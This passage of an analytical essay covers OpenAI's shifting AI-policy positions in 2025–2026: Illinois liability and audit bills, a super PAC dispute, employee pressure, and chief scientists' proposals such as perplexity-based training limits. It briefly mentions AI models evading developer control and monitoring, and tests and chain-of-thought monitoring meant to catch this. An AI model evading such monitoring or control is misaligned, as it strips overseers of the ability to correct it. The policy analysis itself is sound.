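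To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol would summarise the developer's tests, its safeguards and the thresholds at which it would consider a model a critical risk. The developer could set all of these itself. It could skip both the protocol and the report if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The act would lapse once the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

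The shield resembled the liability protection Lehane had requested from the White House in March 2025, so the Illinois bill matched a position OpenAI's policy team already held.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the bill set "the bar very low" because a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when a highly dangerous activity causes harm. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic publicly opposed the bill in mid-April. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and the company backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261.

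### The audit requirement in SB 315

By mid-May OpenAI had reversed its position. It endorsed SB 315, a later version of the bill that Anthropic was backing, and disavowed the shield in SB 3444. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported this from written testimony that had not yet been published. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously later that month, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

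Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to make them pay for an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), explains that from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it complies with the act and whether its internal controls are adequate for that purpose. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and its report must explain each way the company fell short. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

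The table compares SB 3444 as introduced with SB 315 as signed.

| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Any that has begun training a frontier model | Main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| A model evading human control | Not a separate category | A separate category |
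| Published safety plan | A condition for the liability shield | A legal duty from 2028 |
| Outside review | Company discloses whether it uses any | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Civil penalties | None specified | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

The audit tests only whether a company keeps to the law and to its own published framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Even so, New York's legislators had dropped an audit requirement from the original RAISE Act because the industry opposed it, and Transformer thought SB 315 was the first state bill with such a requirement that OpenAI had endorsed. The bill also covers models that evade the control of their developer or user. Lehane had left that danger out of the March 2025 filing, but OpenAI was supporting the bill fourteen months later.

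### OpenAI's account of its first testimony

Caitlin Niedermeyer, who gave the May testimony for OpenAI, told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and to consistency with emerging national standards. She wrote that OpenAI had been "silent on the provision" about liability and that some people had mistaken its silence for approval.

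That is hard to reconcile with how the bill worked. SB 3444 didn't require any developer to publish a safety protocol or a transparency report. It included these documents, and the European and federal alternatives, only as conditions for the shield. Without the shield, the bill would have contained almost nothing for OpenAI to support. Cunningham, the sponsor, had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". In April, a company spokesperson had told WIRED that OpenAI supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

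Niedermeyer's explanation could still be honest in a limited sense. She may have cared mainly about steering states towards a single national standard and seen the shield as necessary to get companies to take part. But in that case, OpenAI accepted the shield knowingly. A spokesperson said in May that getting legislation right was an iterative process, which comes closer to admitting a change of mind.

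OpenAI also gave up little by changing its position, because it was probably not going to get the shield in SB 3444 anyway. Experts had told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. The legislature's record of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists postponed committee deadlines and no vote. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, where it had started.

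### Leading the Future and the May meeting

Employees had been unhappy about SB 3444 before OpenAI dropped the shield, but their larger complaint was about election money. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, started in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in the first round and, according to the super PAC, promised another $25 million for 2026.

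The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and he narrowly lost his primary. By then OpenAI supported the RAISE Act and treated it as a model, while the company's president was paying for a campaign against the law's sponsor.

Lehane was one of several people who advised on setting up the network, including its non-profit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* adds that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied the rumour when asked, but that doesn't confirm it.

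In May 2026, OpenAI employees confronted Lehane about these issues. The account of the meeting comes from one unnamed employee, who told Transformer that it was tense and that staff pressed OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. Employees had also complained to the Global Affairs team about some of the company's own policy actions.

On 1 June OpenAI published a statement on its political activity. The company wrote that it had not donated to super PACs or candidates, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". It described Brockman's involvement as personal and added, in bold type, that no outside political group spoke for it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had shown employees a preview that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal Slack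 messages.

Some of the critics were pleased. The alignment researcher Jason Wolfe, who had objected to Lehane's remarks about "doomers" in April, said he was happy with the company's statement. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, had wanted a document to use with legislators and said "we can now show congressional staff this blogpost".

### Transformer's evidence and the denials

The 1 June statement didn't mention Lehane's early advice. It is also hard to reconcile with text messages that Build American AI head Nathan Leamer sent Transformer on 3 May. Leamer wrote that four entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who did what, he replied that the "corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Vlasto and Zac Moffat, who ran Leading the Future, which in turn funded Leamer's group.

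Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, denied that any part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and said that only Moffat and Vlasto made its decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. She added that Lehane had given advice when the super PAC was starting and had no current role.

The claims about money can mostly be reconciled. If the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future and it passed funds to Build American AI, Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for OpenAI's president. His remark about having a say is harder to reconcile, because he worked in the network and thought that its funders influenced it, and he counted OpenAI among them, whatever the formal arrangements were.

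Brockman himself has maintained that his political donations are tied to OpenAI's broader mission, according to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site relaying a WIRED interview. A donation can be legally personal and still serve the donor's company, and employees who complained to Lehane rather than to Brockman alone evidently saw his donations that way.

The network's positions also changed after OpenAI's did. In 2025 it had run a $10 million campaign for a federal law to override state AI laws. Build American AI then came out in favour of SB 315, "though only after it passed", according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the network's other large donor, opposed both, so the network wasn't simply following that donor. OpenAI may have had influence after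 all, or the network's leaders may have seen which laws were going to pass.

### What Brockman gave up

Lovely's headline credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down. He gave up the second $25 million donation. Stan (2026) summarises the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* reporting in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. About ten days after the June statement, Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He didn't announce this publicly, and it came out only when the *Times* reported it on 30 September.

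Brockman's phrasing left him free to give again later, and the super PAC kept the money it already had. Its main committee reported $75.8 million in receipts by the end of June, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz had separately put in $25 million each, so the missing instalment did not cripple it. Still, withholding half of the $50 million he had promised was a substantial concession, and Brockman said he did it because of the effect on his colleagues.

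The timing suggests that the staff meeting with Lehane in May does not fully explain why Brockman did not make the second payment. In February, Leading the Future had told the *Times* to expect it in the first quarter, but March ended without it. Brockman may already have been having doubts, or he may have been late and then decided not to pay once colleagues complained. Complaints inside OpenAI could also have begun well before anyone outside heard of them.

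Seven employees then gave more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to counter Leading the Future, WIRED reported in July. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) lists the donors known by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000, or about 93 percent of the total. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each.

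Cerón Uribe told WIRED that his four years of safety research might be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. He gave another $200,000 to a group supporting Bores. This is a serious personal commitment, but it is better evidence of his own convictions than of how many colleagues shared them. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, around a hundredth of its opponent's total.

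The donations became public a month after Brockman's Slack message, so publicity about them can't have prompted it. Guardrails Alliance itself attributed his reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI employees accounted for 394 of the signatures, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three staff members whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn. That is nearly 9 percent of OpenAI's workforce, a much broader group than the seven donors.

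Chief executives soon began saying similar things. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The same month Lehane told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks, and that OpenAI was backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI developers. By the end of November Altman and Brockman were proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, using a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested.

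The letter may have influenced at least the wording. Korbak and colleagues, who have an interest in showing how much Wang contributed, credit her with coining the term "pacing" in this sense. But the word did appear in the employees' letter and, within four months, in the title of chief executive Amodei's November essay proposing legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

It is harder to show that the letter changed anyone's mind. Its signatories addressed the government, not their employers, and a chief executive can more easily join a request for government action than a complaint about the company. Also in July, OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, dates the surge of interest in AI safety to that admission. Such an incident gave executives reason to call for stricter rules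 even without the letter.

### Sorting staff pressure from the rest

In each of these cases, staff pushed in the same direction as powerful outsiders. The table lists known events from before or around the time of each change.

| Change in 2026 | Pressure from staff | Pressure from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May: OpenAI disavows the shield and endorses SB 315 | Disappointment over SB 3444 | Anthropic's opposition, legal critics, the bill's poor prospects |
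| 1 June: OpenAI distances itself from Leading the Future | The May meeting with Lehane | Press questions about Lehane and the Brockmans |
| About 11 June: Brockman tells staff he plans no more donations | The same complaints | A boycott of ChatGPT |
| September: chief executives support a slowdown | *Pacing the Frontier* | The Hugging Face break-in, public hostility to AI |

Staff pressure is least needed as an explanation in the Illinois case, because OpenAI had enough other reasons to change its position. A rival was winning credit for opposing the shield, law professors were attacking it in the press, and Illinois had already shown it was willing to regulate AI. In the week of the May testimony, two new polls also found overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's account, said that OpenAI might have come to appreciate the stakes more, or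 that Lehane might simply be "reading the room". It isn't clear that the tense meeting with Lehane took place before the testimony. Employees may have made the company drop its support for the shield sooner, or endorse audits as well, but nobody has published evidence of either.

The June statement is better evidence. Employees had asked OpenAI to clarify its relationship with one organisation, and within weeks it did, with Kwon giving them a preview. Journalists were asking about the same relationship, and Lehane had already been telling them that he disliked some of the super PAC's tactics. But OpenAI could have kept answering journalists one at a time. A formal statement with a sentence in bold about who speaks for the company seems better suited to employees who were embarrassed to be associated with the super PAC.

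Brockman's message is the clearest case, mainly because he told his colleagues that he was withholding the money and let everyone else go on believing that he would pay. He had drawn plenty of anger from outside. *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (Everything-PR News, 17 June 2026) relays a claim by the boycott campaign QuitGPT that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. The campaign was also protesting against his $25 million gift to a super PAC supporting President Trump. To placate those customers, however, he would have had to tell them about his decision. Some of the other hostility came too late to matter, because around 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse Leading the Future's money only in September. By late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) was describing AI super PACs in general as changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

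Technical staff have this leverage because OpenAI needs them and rivals would hire them. This evidence suggests it works best when they want something a leader can grant without losing much. Nobody in these disputes is known to have stopped the company from pursuing a major commercial aim. OpenAI was still fighting restrictions on data centres in the autumn, when Axios reported that it was backing a new group to prevent local moratoriums.

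This evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI's earlier positions came from divided authority or from two-track messaging. Kwon and Lehane may have learned from employees that the policy team had drifted from the company's beliefs, and corrected it. They may equally have known all along and given way when researchers' anger became a problem. But OpenAI reversed what it told the Illinois legislature within about a month, under the same policy chief, which counts against the prediction that positions change slowly under divided authority unless the people drafting them are replaced.

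### Anthropic and the missing test

Anthropic had no comparable fight over election money, because the company, its chief executive and many of its staff gave to the same side. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that advocates AI safety and has ties to three super PACs. Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of them, Public First, which raised much of its second-quarter money from Anthropic executives and employees. This agreement might mean that safety staff have great influence at Anthropic, or only that people who share its leaders' politics choose to work there. A case in which Anthropic's leaders wanted a position that its researchers opposed would be a better test of that influence.

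Some Google employees gave to Public First too, but a donation to an outside group doesn't show whether they tried to change Google's own position. For now, the case that safety staff can change a company's position rests on OpenAI, and much of what is known about its internal arguments comes from leaked messages and one anonymous employee.

The evidence also comes from disputes over bills and political money, and none of the published accounts describes a consultation filing that changed because employees objected. The closest example is Niedermeyer's May testimony, a written submission to legislators that withdrew part of what OpenAI had told them in April. But SB 3444 was before the Illinois Senate for months and attracted national coverage, so employees had time to learn what their company was supporting and object while it could still change its position. OpenAI's March 2025 filing was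 one of thousands of comments, and a researcher who found it on the company's website after the deadline could only have tried to influence the next filing.

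## What chief scientists contribute to policy

A chief scientist works alongside the chief executive and can influence policy more easily than other employees, such as those at OpenAI who had to use staff meetings, Slack and open letters to object to their company's politics in 2026. Ilya Sutskever signed a policy proposal, Jakub Pachocki supplied the measurement for one that others signed, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft praised regulation while his company was reportedly lobbying against some of it.

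### Sutskever and the 2023 post on superintelligence

On 22 May 2023, six days after asking the Senate for AI licensing, Altman published OpenAI's short policy proposal *Governance of superintelligence* with Greg Brockman and Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that the world couldn't just react to events, given "the possibility of existential risk".

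"Governance of superintelligence" proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either by joining a project run by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI's capability could grow each year. It also called for an international authority, similar to the agency that inspects nuclear sites, to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" below that level, on the grounds that existing systems were about as risky as other internet technologies.

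The exemption was consistent with OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels over GPT-3, and a chief scientist now publicly supported it. The exemption also suited a company that made its money from existing systems.

The post lists its three authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did most of the writing. The acknowledgments are more informative because they include both researchers and Anna Makanju, who ran policy at the time. A month later, in a comment to the Commerce Department, OpenAI supported licences for future, highly capable models, much as the post had supported inspections for them. Sutskever may have influenced that comment through the post, or Makanju's team may have influenced both.

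Altman has since written about policy with Pachocki, who now holds Sutskever's old job. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* covers a 2026 post in which the two called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. The proposal outlasted a change of chief scientist, which suggests it is at least as much Altman's idea as Sutskever's or Pachocki's.

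### How perplexity works

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 22 November, he proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies use a single measure, perplexity, to compare their progress and set safety standards.

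Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula as exp(−Σ *p* log *q*), where *p* is the true probability of each option and *q* is the model's. In a finished text, *p* is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token, so the loss at each step is −log *q* for the token that came next. The average loss over the whole text is the log-perplexity, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity.

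Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for an average loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

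OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki expected the next transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50 percent, but said he didn't know what they would be.

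### From Pachocki's essay to Altman's proposal

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would commit not to cross each limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

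Altman quickly backed the chief scientist's essay, calling it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while", according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also connected it to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments in which the companies promised to develop safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that discussing perplexity could help them develop those standards.

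OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* came out eight days after Pachocki's essay, under the names of Altman, Brockman and the company. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

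Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested a limit in 2023 on how fast AI could improve each year, but they didn't explain how to measure it. Pachocki suggested a measure and tied each limit to what people could still monitor, so he shaped the proposal itself.

Other policy documents cite his writing. In a post on the need for new AI policy, OpenAI listed "Jakub's essay" beside its Astra model's abilities as a sign that "policy needs to move". The mention shows that someone working on policy had read his essay, but not that he had reviewed the post.

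### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he published Anthropic's loss figures. But he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit, because it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not what the model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning.

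Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show this. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

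If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

He also worried that companies might respond to a limit by training smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays the concern that companies could also spend the delay finding better training methods.

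In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives an outside estimate of how much improvement a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

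Comparing perplexity across companies is also difficult, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unhappy" a probability of 1/4. If the first treats it as one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives each part a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, though its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to oppose a crude version of the proposal, but that doesn't affect Kaplan's point about o3.

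Pachocki had acknowledged much of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that he listed comparison between companies and progress outside pretraining among the problems with his idea. Larsen and colleagues added that companies could cheat, because a model that could never produce the letter "Z" would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but might still be extremely capable. They still thought a limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party supervised it.

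Kaplan proposed using several measures instead: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Faisal connects this to Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days before using their most advanced new models for AI research.

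In this exchange, both scientists worked out the technical details of proposals that their chief executives, Altman and Amodei, also wanted, which is some evidence against a disagreement among either company's leaders in late 2026. But the scientists were writing mainly for other developers, and this agreement doesn't show that the policy teams would put the same proposals in a filing. OpenAI's next substantial filing on frontier safety would be a good test. If it left out the limits, nobody could plausibly say that Altman and Brockman didn't know the company supported those limits.

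### Horvitz and the ban on state laws

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is a weaker example of a scientist contradicting his company than early coverage suggested, though he is the one usually cited. In June 2025 Congress was considering a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. The Guardian first reported that Horvitz had said the ban would "hold us back". On 24 June it corrected the story and changed the headline to *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*.

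At a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Horvitz told scientists to talk to government agencies, especially any that might be saying "no regulation, this is going to hold us back". In the corrected version, the phrase describes the officials' fear of regulation, not his own opinion of the ban. He said regulation "can speed us up done properly". The first version also quoted him as saying that bans on regulation "could be at odds with making good progress", but the newspaper dropped this quotation without explanation.

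The previous week the Financial Times had reported that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were lobbying the Senate for the ban. Microsoft at first declined to comment, but the corrected article includes a statement from Fred Humphries, who runs Microsoft's US government affairs. He warned against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security" and said the company supported having federal law override state law on the safety and security of frontier models. He wanted to leave states room to act where they traditionally had authority. The ban in the bill was broader, covering AI models and automated decision systems in general. In the published statement, Humphries neither confirmed nor denied that Microsoft was lobbying for the ban.

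Horvitz's and Humphries's views could be compatible, since a person can think that regulation helps science and also want Congress to write it. But the bill would have blocked state laws whether or not Congress replaced them, which is hard to reconcile with Horvitz's enthusiasm for controls.

If the reports of lobbying were right, Horvitz's remarks are slight evidence against the prediction that divided authority would leave only a small gap at Microsoft. Microsoft's reply came from its head of government affairs, which suggests that Horvitz's policy work didn't make him the company's spokesman on policy.

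### Names on the filings

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has also spoken for the company on AI risk. In June 2023 he said that AI was not an existential risk (Pitchers, 2023). That September, in Microsoft's testimony to the Senate, he argued that holding developers and users accountable would let people use AI more widely (Smith, 2023).

Lehane signed OpenAI's 2025 letters, but AI companies have sent governments many other filings, so these letters can't show how often chief scientists sign them. Even a complete list of signatures would be a poor guide to chief scientists' influence. Pachocki isn't a named author of the November 2026 proposal, though it depends on a measure he had put forward eight days earlier. Outsiders can trace the measure to him only because he had published it. If he had suggested it in a meeting or in comments on a draft, the proposal might have read the same,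 and nobody outside OpenAI would have known about his role.

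## Whether policy teams limit what researchers can say

Outsiders learn what OpenAI's researchers think mostly from what the company lets them publish. When a safety report warns of a danger that a policy filing leaves out, the two documents appear to express independent views, as would be expected if researchers and the policy team each controlled their own. But if the policy team, or an executive above it, also decides what researchers may publish, the same people have approved both documents, and it is harder to blame the difference on poor communication between departments.

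Control over publications would also make the gap between researchers' views and company filings look smaller than it is. Suppose safety staff privately think a danger is severe, a reviewer gets them to call it moderate in their paper, and the filing doesn't mention it. Anyone who compared the paper with the filing would see only the difference between a moderate warning and none.

Since 2024, OpenAI has had several disputes with its researchers that are relevant to whether policy teams limit what researchers can say, but these disputes are weak evidence of what happens at Anthropic, Google or Microsoft.

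### Publication review in 2024

A company has ordinary reasons to review a researcher's paper before publication. The paper might reveal a training method, describe a security weakness that a hacker could exploit, or contain a sentence that a plaintiff could quote in a lawsuit. A policy reviewer would worry instead that a legislator might cite the paper in support of a bill the company opposes. Any of these reviews can delay a paper, soften its wording, or block it, so outsiders can't tell which department objected unless someone inside the company tells them.

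In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, on a "chilling effect" among colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kokotajlo also described an "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings of OpenAI" over what was appropriate to publish. The article gives no example of a paper that either department changed or blocked. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about risks crucial, but did not say who reviewed the papers.

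Kokotajlo left OpenAI about four months before Lehane's promotion, so if Kokotajlo was right, the influence began before Lehane ran policy. Kokotajlo was also a committed critic by the time he spoke. Earlier that month, he and another former employee, William Saunders, had written to the sponsor of SB 1047 that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith".

Kokotajlo's account explains why publishing research matters to lobbying. He told Goldman that the plan, as of 2022, was to study long-term risks and get companies to promise how they would respond if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use the results as a template. Under that plan, whoever decides which risk research is published also has some influence over which laws are possible.

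Miles Brundage's complaint was milder. He had led OpenAI's policy research, and by October 2024 he was advising its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that the company's output was "reviewed from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

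Brundage, a research manager, helped shape the rules, so they weren't the work of political staff alone. His phrase "many different angles" suggests that several departments read drafts, but he didn't list them. He also left because he wanted to be less biased and felt he had done much of what he came to do, and he found it hard to rank his reasons. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, summarised the post as a complaint about increasingly restrictive limits, but Brundage's own sentence is vaguer. It could mean that the rules had tightened, or that more people had started reading his drafts as the company became famous.

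OpenAI didn't dispute any of Brundage's account. Its spokesperson wished him well, and the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage listed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the people who had commented on drafts of his post, so Altman probably knew by then that a senior researcher found the review process too strict.

OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. Its economists went to Aaron Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the company moved the rest to other teams. Meyer guessed that the breakup finally made Brundage leave, after he had already lost some of his work on nearer-term policy to Makanju and Lehane. If Meyer is right, the policy team limited Brundage's research by taking over its subjects, without having to censor him. Brundage didn't respond to Meyer's request for comment.

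Two other limits from this period didn't come from the policy team. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, OpenAI had since at least 2019 made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise it and losing equity they had already earned. The practice came to light in May 2024 because Kokotajlo refused to sign. It was more likely the work of lawyers and executives, and it began before Makanju became head of global affairs. Because of these agreements, the scarcity of complaints from former staff before 2024 is poor evidence that they had none.

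The other limit came from Altman, who in 2023 berated Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, over a safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised the company. As a director, Toner needed nobody's permission to publish, but an employee who heard the story could conclude that publishing similar criticism would anger Altman.

### Cunningham and the economists

The next complaint concerned the economists who moved to Chatterji. Tom Cunningham, who had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in September 2025. That December, WIRED cited sources in a report on his farewell message to colleagues. The message described a tension between doing serious research and working as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team had left in recent months.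 Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays WIRED's finding that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about research suggesting that AI could be bad for the economy.

OpenAI defended the rigour of its economic research and pointed to its hiring of Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, also responded to the complaint.

Chatterji's appointment supports both sides. As a former government economist, he was well qualified to run a serious research team. But OpenAI itself says Lehane pushed to hire him, and a policy chief who helps choose the head of a research team has some influence over it even if he never reads a draft. Lehane had also already used the company's research for advocacy, in a March 2025 filing that linked to a paper on students' use of ChatGPT.

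None of this shows who held back a paper, if anyone did. It could have been Chatterji as the team's manager, the communications staff, Lehane or Kwon. Cunningham's phrase suggests that the research was serving the policy team's purposes, but his colleagues may have avoided awkward topics without being told to. Only a few words of his message are public, and they come from people WIRED didn't name. Cunningham now studies AI capabilities at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, according to his staff profile there, *Tom Cunningham*.

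His complaint is more directly relevant to filings than Brundage's. A labour department will probably treat a company's economics paper as evidence but discount a lobbyist's letter. If the company published the encouraging results and withheld the discouraging ones, it could mislead officials without saying anything false, and its economists and lobbyists would appear to agree independently.

### Safety staff under research management

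In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took a new post as vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change to employees in a memo. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his job temporarily. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

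The change makes research managers, rather than Lehane, the people most likely to stop a safety paper, and their interests differ from his. Glaese is responsible for both research progress and safety, so a finding that would delay a model puts those responsibilities in conflict. She may also have more power than a separate head of safety would to get an awkward paper published, because the people it would embarrass also report to her.

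Early evidence doesn't suggest that the merger silenced anyone. In September, OpenAI's safety staff published a call for stricter conditions on training than any Global Affairs had proposed in June. If Lehane's team could veto safety publications, it either had no objection to this one or chose not to block it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

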